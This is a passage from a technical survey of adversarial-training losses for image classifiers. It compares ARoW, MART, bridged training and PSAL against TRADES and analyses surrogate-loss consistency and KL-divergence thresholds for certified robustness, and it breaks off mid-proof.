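On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues set β to 6 for TRADES and λ to 3 for ARoW. ARoW's formula doubles λ, so its consistency term is 6 · KL · (1 − q_y), where q_y is the perturbed input's true-class probability. This term can never exceed the 6 · KL of TRADES. At these settings, ARoW mainly relaxes the penalty where q_y is already high. The weight also makes the term depend on the label, since raising q_y lowers the loss.

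### What reweighting gained

Yang and colleagues trained all the methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 and averaged three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

MART scores one point higher than TRADES under PGD but 2.5 points lower under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to gradient masking, which is discussed in a later section. MART's score also depends heavily on the training recipe. Yang and colleagues gave it a lower weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than the other methods because it worked poorly with the usual value. In a separate comparison, MART scored 48.94% when its weights were averaged over training and 50.95% when they were not, both below TRADES.

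*Bridged Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also reports MART slightly behind TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at 48.25% to 48.90%. On CIFAR-100, however, MART led TRADES in Yang's experiments, 29.68% to 29.07%.

A variant called CoW (Confidence Weighted Regularization) reverses MART's weighting by multiplying KL by 2p_y, so the term counts most on inputs that the model confidently gets right. CoW's clean accuracy was 88.53%, and its lowest accuracy under any of AutoAttack's four component attacks was 54.79%, compared with 51.28% for MART. Yang and colleagues conclude that MART's weight is probably suboptimal. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the weight, because CoW fits the labels on clean inputs while MART fits them on perturbed ones.

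The theorem offered for CoW is also wrong for three or more classes. Its proof assumes that a correct prediction has a probability above 1/2, but the top class can have a probability of 0.4. If the true class is the top class with probability 0.4 on every clean input, and the attack changes every prediction, the robust error is 1 but the claimed bound is 0.8. CoW's good results therefore have no more theoretical support than MART's.

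The evidence for ARoW is better, but not all of its 0.84-point lead over TRADES comes from reweighting. ARoW also uses label smoothing, and adding that to TRADES raises its score to 54.66%, which cuts the lead to about half a point. Without weight averaging, ARoW was slightly behind TRADES (52.95% to 53.16%), though its clean accuracy was still 2 points higher.

The strongest evidence comes from a sweep of λ on a ResNet-18, where ARoW offered a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, at least against TRADES at β = 6. At λ = 2.5, ARoW matched the robust accuracy of TRADES (49.66% vs. 49.63%) and had higher clean accuracy (85.30% vs. 82.41%). At λ = 5, it matched the clean accuracy of TRADES and had higher robust accuracy (51.33% vs. 49.63%).

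The gains also occurred roughly where the weighting should produce them. Yang and colleagues sorted the test images into four groups by how robustly a model trained with Mądry's method classified them. In the least robust group, the number of images that withstood PGD rose from 317 with TRADES to 357 with ARoW, a 13% increase. In the most robust group, it rose from 3,524 to 3,529.

The gains also varied by class, which matters because TRADES tends to be much less accurate on some classes than on others. Worst-class clean accuracy rose from 67.1% to 74.5%, and worst-class accuracy under PGD rose from 27.1% to 31.1%. Yang and colleagues call the fairness gain an unexpected by-product, but it makes sense if the less accurate classes contain more of the vulnerable images.

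With 500,000 extra images and a WideResNet-28-10, ARoW reached 60.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 60.57% for a TRADES model with the same activation function and weight averaging. The difference in clean accuracy was larger, with 91.57% for ARoW and 90.47% for TRADES.

### Two losses inside KL

Cui's decoupled KL loss starts from a different complaint, about how KL produces its gradient. The previous section gave the derivative of KL(p||q) for the k-th clean logit as p_k (log(p_k/q_k) − KL(p||q)). Write g_kj for the gap between logits k and j on the clean input, and g′_kj for the same gap on the perturbed input. The derivative can then take the form

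p_k Σ_j p_j (g_kj − g′_kj).

This is also the derivative of a weighted squared error,

¼ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k (g_jk − g′_jk)²,

provided that the weights p_j p_k and the perturbed gaps stay fixed. For the perturbed logits, the derivative q_k − p_k is that of ordinary cross-entropy with the clean output p as a "soft label", a target that spreads its probability over several classes. KL therefore trains a network exactly as the sum of these two losses would. The squared error moves the clean logits, and the cross-entropy moves the perturbed ones.

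In the running example, the perturbation changes the cat–dog gap from 0.2 to −0.2, the cat–fox gap from 2.5 to 1.9 and the dog–fox gap from 2.3 to 2.1. The weighted squared error is 0.0226, almost the same as the KL of 0.0228. The two are always close when the logits change little.

The decomposition exposes two weaknesses. One is that the squared error can drop out of training. In knowledge distillation, a small network learns to copy the outputs of a larger, fixed one. The squared error produces gradients only through p, so if the fixed output takes the place of p, only the cross-entropy trains the small network. The same happens in virtual adversarial training. Cui's improved KL loss removes this asymmetry so that the squared error always has an effect.

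The other weakness is that the weights come from the output on a single image. With a clean output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the cat–dog gap has a weight of only 0.0098, compared with 0.227 in the running example. The squared error then penalizes changes in that gap only weakly, however large they are. If the confident output is wrong, the weights are also a poor guide to which gaps matter. The improved loss adds information from beyond the individual image to encourage consistency within each class.

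Cui tested the loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and claimed state-of-the-art results in both adversarial training and distillation. The RobustBench comparison in the previous section suggests the effect on robustness is small, about 0.4 points. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a later journal article by Cui, Zhu and colleagues, starts from the same decomposition.

### Changing the divergence

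Another option is to replace KL entirely, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from the outputs p and q to their mean. It is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), while KL has no upper limit.

For small changes in the prediction, replacing KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence is much like dividing β by four. In the running example, Jensen–Shannon is 0.0057, a quarter of KL, and the ratio is about the same for any small change. For extreme changes, the ratio is lower. If the probability of one of two classes falls from 0.999 to 0.001, KL is 6.9 and Jensen–Shannon is only 0.69, so a few badly unstable inputs have less influence on the total under Jensen–Shannon.

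Kim and colleagues compared how smoothly models respond to perturbations after training, and measured this with KL, Jensen–Shannon and sliced Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far probability has to move). The three gave similar overall results, but training on each of them could still produce different models. SCORE, which a later section covers, trains with a squared error instead.

### Bridged adversarial training

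Kim and colleagues kept KL but divided it into smaller steps. They had noticed that models trained with TRADES and with Mądry's method behaved very differently despite similar robust accuracy. They measured the margin of an input as the probability of the true class minus that of the strongest other class. Mądry's method produced large margins, many close to 1, but its outputs changed a lot under attack, while TRADES produced smaller margins and steadier outputs.

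They attribute this to a conflict between the KL term and the clean cross-entropy. An attack usually lowers the true-class probability and raises that of a competitor. Gradient descent on KL narrows the difference between the clean and adversarial outputs partly by lowering the true-class probability on the clean input, as it did with "cat" in the running example. When they tracked the gradients of the two terms during training, the gradients pushed the margin in opposite directions from the 3rd epoch to the 40th. A larger perturbation radius makes the conflict worse because the two outputs are further apart.

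Bridged adversarial training inserts one or more points between x and x′. With one such point x̃, halfway along the straight line, and p̃ as the output there, the consistency term becomes

KL(p||p̃) + KL(p̃||q).

In the running example, the halfway input is 0.9, where "cat" and "dog" tie at 0.474. The KL for each of the two steps is 0.0057, for a total of 0.0114, half the original KL. The derivative for the clean "cat" logit also halves, from 0.104 to 0.052. This is because, in Cui's decomposition, the gradient on the clean logits is proportional to the change in the logit gaps, and the first step covers only half of that change.

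For two classes, Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on robust error similar to the one for TRADES. If the prediction differs between the ends of the path, it must change in at least one step, so a sum of penalties over the steps still penalizes the change. Like the TRADES theorem, the bound uses products of scores, and there is again no proof for replacing those products with KL.

They compared the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

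| Dataset and radius | Mądry's method | TRADES | MART | Bridged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% / 88.6% | 98.9% / 92.3% | 98.8% / 89.6% | 98.8% / 92.2% |
| MNIST, 0.45 | 11.4% / 11.4% | 99.4% / 0.5% | 13.1% / 0.9% | 97.7% / 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85.7% / 50.9% | 82.2% / 48.9% | 77.5% / 48.3% | 84.8% / 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 72.4% / 24.2% | 70.0% / 14.6% | 66.0% / 23.2% | 77.6% / 25.1% |

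The most striking difference is on MNIST at a radius of 0.45, where bridging avoided the failures of the other two methods. Mądry's method produced a model that gives every image the same label, and TRADES produced one that classifies clean digits but has almost no robustness.

Bridging must do more than act as a smaller β in TRADES, although one halfway point does roughly halve the KL penalty on small changes. TRADES also failed at large radii on MNIST with β = 1, and in Zhang's sweep on CIFAR-10, lowering β reduced robust accuracy, whereas bridging raised it.

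The CIFAR-10 comparison has other problems. Bridged training searched for perturbations with cross-entropy, while TRADES by definition uses KL, so some of the gain may come from this difference in the search. The TRADES baseline was also weak, at 48.9%. The original TRADES model on RobustBench scores about 4 points higher, though it used a somewhat larger network, and its score is also above the bridged model's 52.4%.

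With 500,000 additional unlabelled images, bridging barely beat TRADES at the usual radius of 8/255 (59.54% to 59.45%). At 16/255 it led by 2.7 points (27.70% to 24.96%), and its clean accuracy was also higher (84.07% to 78.20%).

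## The case for choosing the surrogate by its guarantee

The researchers who reweighted or reshaped the KL term judged their changes mainly by accuracy under attack. Some learning theorists apply a stricter test and accept a surrogate loss only with a proof that minimising it also minimises robust error. Both TRADES and the worst-case cross-entropy that Mądry and colleagues minimise fail this test.

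An upper bound on robust error, like the one in the TRADES theorem, helps only if training can make it small. On some problems, even its lowest value doesn't rule out a model with the worst possible robust error, so having such a bound isn't enough to justify choosing a surrogate.

### Calibration, consistency and bounds

Statistical consistency is demanding because it must hold for every sequence of models whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, whose label is +1 with some fixed probability. H-consistency and H-calibration measure loss and error against the lowest values that models in the class H can achieve.

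An H-consistency bound is a stronger guarantee than H-consistency. It has the form "excess robust error ≤ g(excess surrogate risk)", where g is an increasing function. If g(0) = 0, the bound implies H-consistency and also limits how far robust error can be from its minimum when training stops early.

In ordinary classification with no restriction on the model, calibration and consistency are equivalent, because the model's output at one input doesn't constrain its output at another. Under adversarial attack, the perturbation sets of neighbouring inputs overlap, so the prediction at one point affects the robust error at many others. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that calibration is still necessary for consistency in this setting but may not be sufficient.

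### An input with two equally likely labels

Suppose the data consist of a single input x, whose label is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A classifier that predicts +1 throughout the perturbation set has a robust error of 1/2, and no classifier can do better. A model whose score is +1/n at x and −1/n everywhere else in the perturbation set predicts +1 at x and −1 at every other point. For either label, it misclassifies some input in the set, so its robust error is 1.

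The model's probability for the label +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). As n grows, both scores approach zero and both outputs approach 50–50:

| n | Clean cross-entropy | KL | Cross-entropy + 6 · KL | Worst-case cross-entropy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8133 | 0.4621 | 3.5860 | 1.3133 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.6944 | 0.0050 | 0.7244 | 0.7444 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6932 | 0.00005 | 0.6935 | 0.6982 | 1 |

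The TRADES loss (cross-entropy plus 6 times KL) can't go below ln 2, or 0.6931, because cross-entropy on a 50–50 label is at least ln 2 and KL is never negative. The loss in the table therefore approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at twice the best possible value. Increasing β, the weight on the KL term, wouldn't change this, because that term goes to zero.

A score that falls linearly from +1/n at x to −1/n at one edge of the perturbation set has the same limits as the score with the sudden jump, and even a linear model can produce it.

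For any n, a constant score of +1/n has a lower TRADES loss than the jumping score (0.6944 instead of 0.7244 at n = 10), so training might end at the constant classifier. But consistency covers every sequence of models that approaches the minimum. Here the minimum is a score of exactly zero, which a tiny change can turn into either the constant classifier or the jumping one.

The same models are counterexamples for every convex worst-case loss. A function φ is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with the hinge and logistic losses. The average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is therefore at least φ(0), so no model can have an expected loss below φ(0) on a 50–50 label. For the ±1/n model, the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n) under either label, which tends to φ(0) as n grows. Mądry's objective with two classes is a loss of this kind.

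Without an attacker, the example would be harmless, because any prediction on a 50–50 label is wrong half the time, whatever the sign of the score. Under attack, the sign should stay the same across the perturbation set, but a convex loss doesn't enforce this when the scores are close to zero.

### Losses that pass the test

To rule out the ±1/n models, a loss must be higher for a score near zero than for a firm prediction. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − a/ρ)), has this property. It is 1 for scores on the wrong side of zero, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. On the 50–50 input, a score near zero has an expected loss of about 1. A score of ρ or more has an expected loss of 1/2, because its loss is 0 under one label and 1 under the other.

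Bao, Scott and Sugiyama studied such losses for linear classifiers in 2020. They considered bounded losses for which φ(a) + φ(−a) is highest around zero and falls off on both sides, proved that many of them are calibrated, and concluded that they are also consistent.

Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) showed in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that the conclusion was wrong. They constructed a distribution on the unit disk in which labels follow a linear rule and then flip at random with carefully chosen, uneven probabilities. The original rule is still the best linear classifier under attack, but minimising a continuous surrogate produces a classifier far from it. Therefore, no continuous loss of the usual kind is H-consistent for linear models on every distribution, whether or not it includes a search for the worst perturbation.

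Awasthi and colleagues proved that convex worst-case losses are not even calibrated. The result applies to any class H that contains the zero function and can assign either label to the whole of any perturbation set. Networks with one hidden layer meet these conditions if inputs very close to the origin are excluded. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a principled surrogate may help explain why robust accuracy is so far below clean accuracy in practice. They also show that the ρ-margin loss is H-consistent for linear models if some model in H attains the lowest surrogate risk and some general conditions hold.

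Meunier and colleagues objected that Bao's and Awasthi's groups count a score of exactly zero as an error under both labels. Under this convention, convex losses fail on the 50–50 input even without an attacker, because a score of zero minimises the loss but has an error of 1. That contradicts the standard result that many convex losses are consistent in ordinary classification. The objection is fair, but changing the convention doesn't make convex losses consistent under attack, because the scores in the ±1/n example are never zero.

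With the convention corrected, Meunier and colleagues proved that a continuous loss can be calibrated under attack only if zero does not minimise φ(a) + φ(−a). For most ordinary losses, this condition is also sufficient. It rules out all convex losses and the plain sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^a), whose sum is the same at every score. Shifting the sigmoid right by 1 satisfies the condition, because the average loss when both labels are equally likely is then 0.73 at a score of zero and approaches 0.5 for large scores. They could not prove that shifted losses are also consistent.

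Frank and Niles-Weed later completed the proof in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023). A worst-case loss is consistent for every two-class distribution exactly when its lowest expected value on a 50–50 label is below φ(0). The shifted sigmoid and the ρ-margin loss meet this condition. This is compatible with the 2021 result for linear models because here the model can be any function.

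### When a convex loss is safe

A convex loss can still be consistent for a particular distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) went much further in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*. They claimed that for every distribution with a density, where no single point has any probability, a worst-case loss is consistent under attack whenever the plain loss is consistent without one. The logistic loss would then be safe on all such data.

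The 50–50 example also works when the probability is spread out, so the 2022 theorem can't be right as stated, even though it excludes distributions that put all the probability on one point. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, takes both classes to be uniform over a ball whose radius equals the perturbation radius. The score is −1/n at the centre and +1/n everywhere else. A perturbation can move any point in the ball to the centre, so every input can receive either prediction. The robust error is again 1, and the worst-case convex loss again tends to its minimum as n grows.

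*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for two-class data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible robust error, and several classifiers may share that error. Frank calls the classifier unique up to degeneracy if any two of them differ only on points whose labels could be changed in any combination without raising the error.

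In the ball example, "always +1" and "always −1" both have the lowest possible error of 1/2. Labelling the centre −1 and the rest +1 mixes the two and raises the error to 1. The best classifier is therefore not unique, and the convex loss fails.

Suppose two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same variance and with means of 0 and 2. Frank reports that the best classifier is unique exactly when the perturbation radius is below 1, half the distance between the means. At a radius of 1, an attacker can shift every input from the class with mean 0 to the right by 1 and every input from the other class to the left by 1. The two distributions then coincide, and every shifted input is equally likely to belong to either class. A convex loss can therefore fail even when the original data contain no ambiguous inputs, because an attacker can create them.

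If the two classes are normally distributed with the same mean and different variances, a convex loss is consistent at every perturbation radius. It is also consistent whenever the classes are more than twice the perturbation radius apart. But for some distributions, the best classifier is unique without an attacker and not unique at any positive radius. Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions avoid this problem, and there is no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

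The 2025 paper adds rates of convergence. Frank proves that, for a loss that passes the test on every distribution, excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. In the corresponding bound for ordinary classification, the constant is 1 divided by the difference between φ(0) and the lowest expected loss on a 50–50 label. That constant is 2 for the ρ-margin loss and about 4.3 for the sigmoid shifted by 1. A convex loss has a bound only on distributions where it is consistent, and the bound depends on the distribution. All of these bounds are for two classes, and nobody knows whether they are the best possible.

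### Two problems on which TRADES fails

The theorems on worst-case losses don't cover TRADES, which adds a separate consistency term to a clean loss. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) showed that TRADES can fail even on a realizable problem, meaning one with a perfectly robust solution and no label noise.

The classifiers are linear, with score w·x, and the weight vector w must have length 1. An attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, so a prediction is safe only if the score is on the correct side of zero by more than 0.1. The data consist of two pairs of points:

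- (0, −0.109) with label +1 and (0, 0.109) with label −1;
- (0.994, −0.109) with label +1 and (−0.994, 0.109) with label −1.

The weight vector (0, −1) classifies every point correctly, with a score of size 0.109, so its robust error is zero. Suppose the outer pair, with first coordinates ±0.994, makes up 90% of the data. The table uses the two-class TRADES loss from the theorem, with natural logarithms and λ = 1.

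| Weight vector | Score on inner pair | Score on outer pair | TRADES loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0.109 | 0.109 | 1.33 | 0 |
| (0.994, −0.109) | 0.012 | 1.000 | 0.73 | 10% |

Every fully robust direction has a TRADES loss of at least 1.10. Minimizing the loss therefore increases the scores on the outer pair, which was already safe, and leaves the inner pair open to attack. When the outer pair is this common, no positive λ moves the minimum into the robust directions.

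The failure depends on fixing the length of w. If w could grow, the TRADES loss would tend to zero along any robust direction, while the consistency term for the inner pair would grow without limit along (0.994, −0.109). Minimising the loss would then find a robust classifier. Real networks fall between these two cases, because they can scale up their logits but weight decay discourages it.

The other problem has label noise. Inputs are uniform on the unit circle, and a quarter of them have 50–50 labels. The consistency term has the same average for every direction of w, so λ makes no difference and TRADES reduces to ordinary logistic regression. The TRADES loss is lowest when w points at 18.4° to the horizontal, where the robust error is 20.8%. Robust error is lowest at 5.7°, where it is 17.3%.

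### PSAL

Awasthi and colleagues propose an alternative, the principled smooth adversarial loss (PSAL). It starts from a worst-case loss such as the ρ-margin loss, taken over the perturbed inputs. If φ is Lipschitz with constant μ, meaning that it never changes faster than μ times the change in the score, the worst-case loss is at most the clean loss plus μ times the largest change in the score. For two classes, this gives

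φ(y·f(x)) + ν · max |f(x) − f(x′)|,

with ν at least μ. Like TRADES, it has a clean term and a consistency term.

With more than two classes, PSAL works on the gaps between the true class's score and each of the other scores. The clean term sums φ over these gaps, and the consistency term is ν times the largest distance that a perturbation can move the vector of gaps. Both terms therefore use the label, whereas in TRADES only the clean term does.

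On the four-point problem, the two-class version finds the robust classifier when ρ is 0.109, but the consistency term doesn't contribute to this result. The most a perturbation can change the score of a linear model of length 1 is 0.1, whatever the model's direction, so the term is constant. The improvement comes entirely from the clean ρ-margin loss, which stops falling once a score reaches ρ, so raising the outer pair's scores further doesn't reduce it. The improvement also depends on the choice of ρ. The theorem compares TRADES at every λ with the smooth loss at one favourable ρ, but at ρ = 1, the value that the CIFAR-10 experiments use, minimising the same smooth loss again leaves the inner pair unprotected.

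### How much the PSAL guarantee covers

For multi-class problems, Awasthi and colleagues first prove an H-consistency bound for the worst-case ρ-margin loss summed over the gaps. The hypothesis class H must treat all labels alike and contain, for any input, a model that ranks the labels in the same order throughout the perturbation set, with gaps of at least ρ. Linear models and ordinary neural networks meet these conditions for a suitable ρ.

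PSAL is meant to be an upper bound on this ρ-margin loss, which leads to the guarantee

R_rob(h) − R*_rob ≤ R_PSAL(h) − R*_ρ + M_ρ − M_rob.

Here R*_rob and R*_ρ are the lowest robust error and the lowest worst-case ρ-margin risk within H, and M_rob and M_ρ are the corresponding minimizability gaps. A minimizability gap is the lowest average loss a single model in H can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses reachable at each input separately. It is positive when no single model in H can reach the lowest loss at every input, and further training doesn't reduce it.

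The right-hand side subtracts the lowest ρ-margin risk instead of the lowest PSAL risk, so it may stay large even when a model minimises PSAL perfectly. This happens with the 50–50 input. The experiments use convex functions for φ, the base-2 logistic loss for CIFAR-10 and the exponential loss for CIFAR-100. With either one, the PSAL loss of the ±1/n models tends to its minimum of 1, but their robust error is still 1. The lowest ρ-margin risk is 1/2 and both minimizability gaps are zero, so the guarantee becomes 1/2 ≤ 1/2, which is correct but doesn't rule out the worst possible classifier.

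A non-convex φ would avoid this problem but would make training harder. The ρ-margin loss, for example, is flat for scores on the wrong side of zero, so a badly misclassified input contributes no gradient.

The experimental settings also don't meet the derivation's conditions. With c classes, the proof in the paper's appendix requires ν to be at least √(c − 1) times μ, though the main theorem states only ν ≥ μ. For CIFAR-10, where μ is 1, ν must therefore be at least 3, but the experiments use 1. They also square the distance in the consistency term. Suppose a perturbation shrinks all nine gaps for an image from 0.5 to 0. The PSAL loss is then about 8.4, which is below the worst-case ρ-margin loss of 9 that it should bound from above.

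Awasthi and colleagues argue that the minimizability gaps vanish in practice because real problems are realizable. Their evidence is that a network can easily reach 100% robust accuracy when trained on the training and test images together. This shows that a network can fit those images, but the guarantee is about the whole distribution they come from.

Realizability would also remove much of the objection to the older losses. Meunier and colleagues proved that on realizable distributions, with no restriction on the model, every loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification is consistent under attack. TRADES is also safe in that setting because a sufficiently flexible model can drive its loss to zero. As the loss approaches zero, the clean outputs put nearly all their probability on the true class and the perturbed outputs nearly match them. TRADES therefore fails only on problems where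 noise or a restricted class of models keeps the loss away from zero.

None of these guarantees cover the training procedure. They concern risks averaged over the true distribution, while training uses a finite sample. PSAL also uses ten steps of PGD for the inner search, which may miss the worst perturbation, and stochastic gradient descent on a neural network may not reach the minimum. (The non-zero-sum method of Robey and colleagues, which a later section covers, changes the search itself.)

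### Measured gains

Awasthi and colleagues compared PSAL with a carefully tuned TRADES on the same networks, with no extra training images and a radius of 8/255. They averaged three runs of each. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Clean: TRADES | Clean: PSAL | AutoAttack: TRADES | AutoAttack: PSAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.33% | 86.07% | 55.19% | 55.66% |
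| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.21% | 86.71% | 56.70% | 57.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.34% | 86.63% | 57.05% | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.56% | 62.25% | 29.93% | 30.63% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34-20 | 93.03% | 94.31% | 57.84% | 58.08% |

PSAL is ahead in every row, by 1.3 to 1.7 points in clean accuracy and by 0.2 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the robust gains are about two to three times the standard deviation between runs, so they are probably real, but they are small. Moving TRADES from the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks to the middle one adds 1.5 points under AutoAttack, about three times as much as switching to PSAL.

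PSAL led by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on SVHN under 40 steps of PGD on the margin, but by only 0.7 and 0.2 points under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. The experimenters had also used the 40-step attack to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep.

It's also unclear whether the guarantee caused the remaining gains. PSAL and TRADES differ in their clean losses as well as their consistency terms, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. ARoW, which has no consistency guarantee, led TRADES on CIFAR-10 by at least as much, though the training recipe was different.

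With PSAL, clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still differ by about 30 points. The 2021 paper suggested that an unprincipled surrogate might explain much of this gap, in which case a properly chosen loss should have closed more of it. But PSAL as trained is a poor test, because its convex φ fails on the same 50–50 input as TRADES.

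## When a small divergence guarantees the same class

For each clean output p, there is an exact threshold T such that any perturbed output q whose KL from p is below T has the same top class. T depends on how far p's top class leads the others, so a KL of 0.02 may be too small to change the prediction for one image but large enough to change it for another.

### Deriving the threshold

Let a and b be the largest and second-largest probabilities in p, with a > b. The prediction can change only if q gives some other class at least as much probability as the original top class. T is the smallest KL divergence at which this can happen.

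Suppose first that q gives p's runner-up class at least as much probability as p's top class. KL(p||q) is the sum of two terms. The first is the KL divergence between p and q after merging these two classes into one. It is never negative, and it is zero if q leaves the combined probability a + b and all the other classes unchanged. The second is a + b times the KL divergence between the ways p and q divide probability between the two classes. The output p gives its top class more than half of their combined probability, while q must give that class at most half. The second term grows as q's split moves away from p's, so it is smallest when q splits the probability evenly.

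The closest q therefore gives (a + b)/2 to each of the top two classes and leaves the rest alone. Putting this q into the formula for KL gives

T = a ln(2a/(a+b)) + b ln(2b/(a+b)).

A lower-ranked class would need a larger increase in probability to become the predicted class. Replacing b with that class's smaller probability always raises the value of the formula, so T covers a change to any class.

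For the clean output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the closest q is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), at a KL of 0.147. Moving slightly more probability to the second class changes the prediction at a KL barely above 0.147, so no higher threshold would guarantee the same class. The table gives T for four clean outputs, along with two other thresholds explained below.

| Clean output | T | Half the squared gap | Threshold for KL(q‖p) |
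|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.320 | 0.511 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

T is at most ln 2, or about 0.693, and reaches that value only when the model is certain. In the cat, dog and fox example, T is 0.0048 and KL is 0.0228, almost five times as large, so the same class is not guaranteed, and the prediction does change.

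### A simpler condition from Pinsker's inequality

A simpler test compares the top-two gap, a − b, with the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. The top class can lose at most TV in probability and any other class can gain at most TV, so the prediction can change only if the gap is at most 2·TV. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) uses the same step for classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of an input.

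By Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least 2·TV². Together, the two facts imply that a changed prediction requires a KL of at least half the squared gap, so any smaller KL guarantees the same class.

This condition guarantees the same class but is stricter than necessary. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) uses a sharper form of the inequality, which adds (4/9)·TV⁴ to the right-hand side. For the clean output (0.9, 0.1), this raises the divergence limit from 0.320 to 0.331, while the exact limit is 0.368.

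Pinsker's condition rules out more cases unnecessarily when there are many classes. For small gaps, T is roughly the squared gap divided by 2(a + b), so Pinsker's condition is too strict by a factor of about 1/(a + b). With two classes, that factor is 1. But if a model with hundreds of classes gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, T is 0.0085, while Pinsker's threshold, half the squared gap, is only 0.00125.

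### KL in the other direction

KL(q||p) has its own threshold. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a lemma about the Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with a parameter α that tends to KL as α approaches 1. The lemma gives the smallest divergence of q from p at which the top class can change. In the limit α → 1, the threshold is

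−ln(1 − (√a − √b)²).

The closest q now gives the top two classes equal probabilities proportional to √(ab) and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. (The published proof has a sign error in the formula for q, but the lemma is correct.) *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives the same expression using convex duality instead.

T is the relevant threshold for TRADES, which uses KL(p||q). The reverse thresholds in the table are slightly higher than T, but this doesn't make the reverse direction safer, because KL(q||p) and KL(p||q) are different quantities.

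Li and colleagues used their lemma to build classifiers with a proven guarantee. At test time, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common answer. The vote shares act as p. If an attacker moves the image by a distance L, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of noisy images is L²/(2σ²). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which restates the result, explains that passing both distributions through the same classifier can't increase the divergence. So if L²/(2σ²) is below the threshold, the most common answer can't change. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this covers every L up to about 1.01σ, and other values of α extend this range slightly. On MNIST with σ = 0.7, the method guaranteed at least 51% accuracy against any attack with L below 1.4. The 2019 paper then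 proved a tighter bound for the same kind of classifier.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) uses limits on a broader family of divergences, which includes KL, to certify predictions against an attacker who also tampers with the training data. The method requires training 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST.

TRADES has no comparable formula for how far the output can move. Its inner search finds one perturbation with a high KL, and the threshold applies only to the model's outputs on the clean input and on that perturbed input. A guarantee for the whole perturbation set would need the maximum KL over the set, which the search may miss.

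### Why KL doesn't bound the disagreement indicator

Two pairs of outputs show how poorly KL alone tracks the predicted class:

- From (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the class changes at a KL of 0.0008.
- From (0.99, 0.01) to (0.55, 0.45), the class stays the same at a KL of 0.54.

The KL divergence is about 680 times larger for the pair that agrees. The thresholds account for both results, since T is 0.0002 for the first clean output and 0.637 for the second.

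A KL above T doesn't imply a changed prediction either. If the clean output is (0.51, 0.49) and the perturbed output is (0.99, 0.01), KL is 1.57, but the model has only become more confident in the same class. No value of KL guarantees that the class has changed, because q can keep the original top class while its probability for another class approaches zero, which makes KL grow without limit.

Increasing β can't fix the problem either. For β · KL to reach 1, the first pair above needs a β of 1,250, and a pair with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 needs about 125,000.

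### Cross-entropy does bound it

The cross-entropy between the two outputs, −Σ p_k ln q_k, is at least ln 2 whenever the top classes differ. Dividing it by ln 2 therefore gives an upper bound on the disagreement indicator for any number of classes.

To prove this, suppose we independently draw one class from p and one from q. The draws match with probability Σ p_k q_k. Let A be the top class of p and B the top class of q, with A ≠ B.

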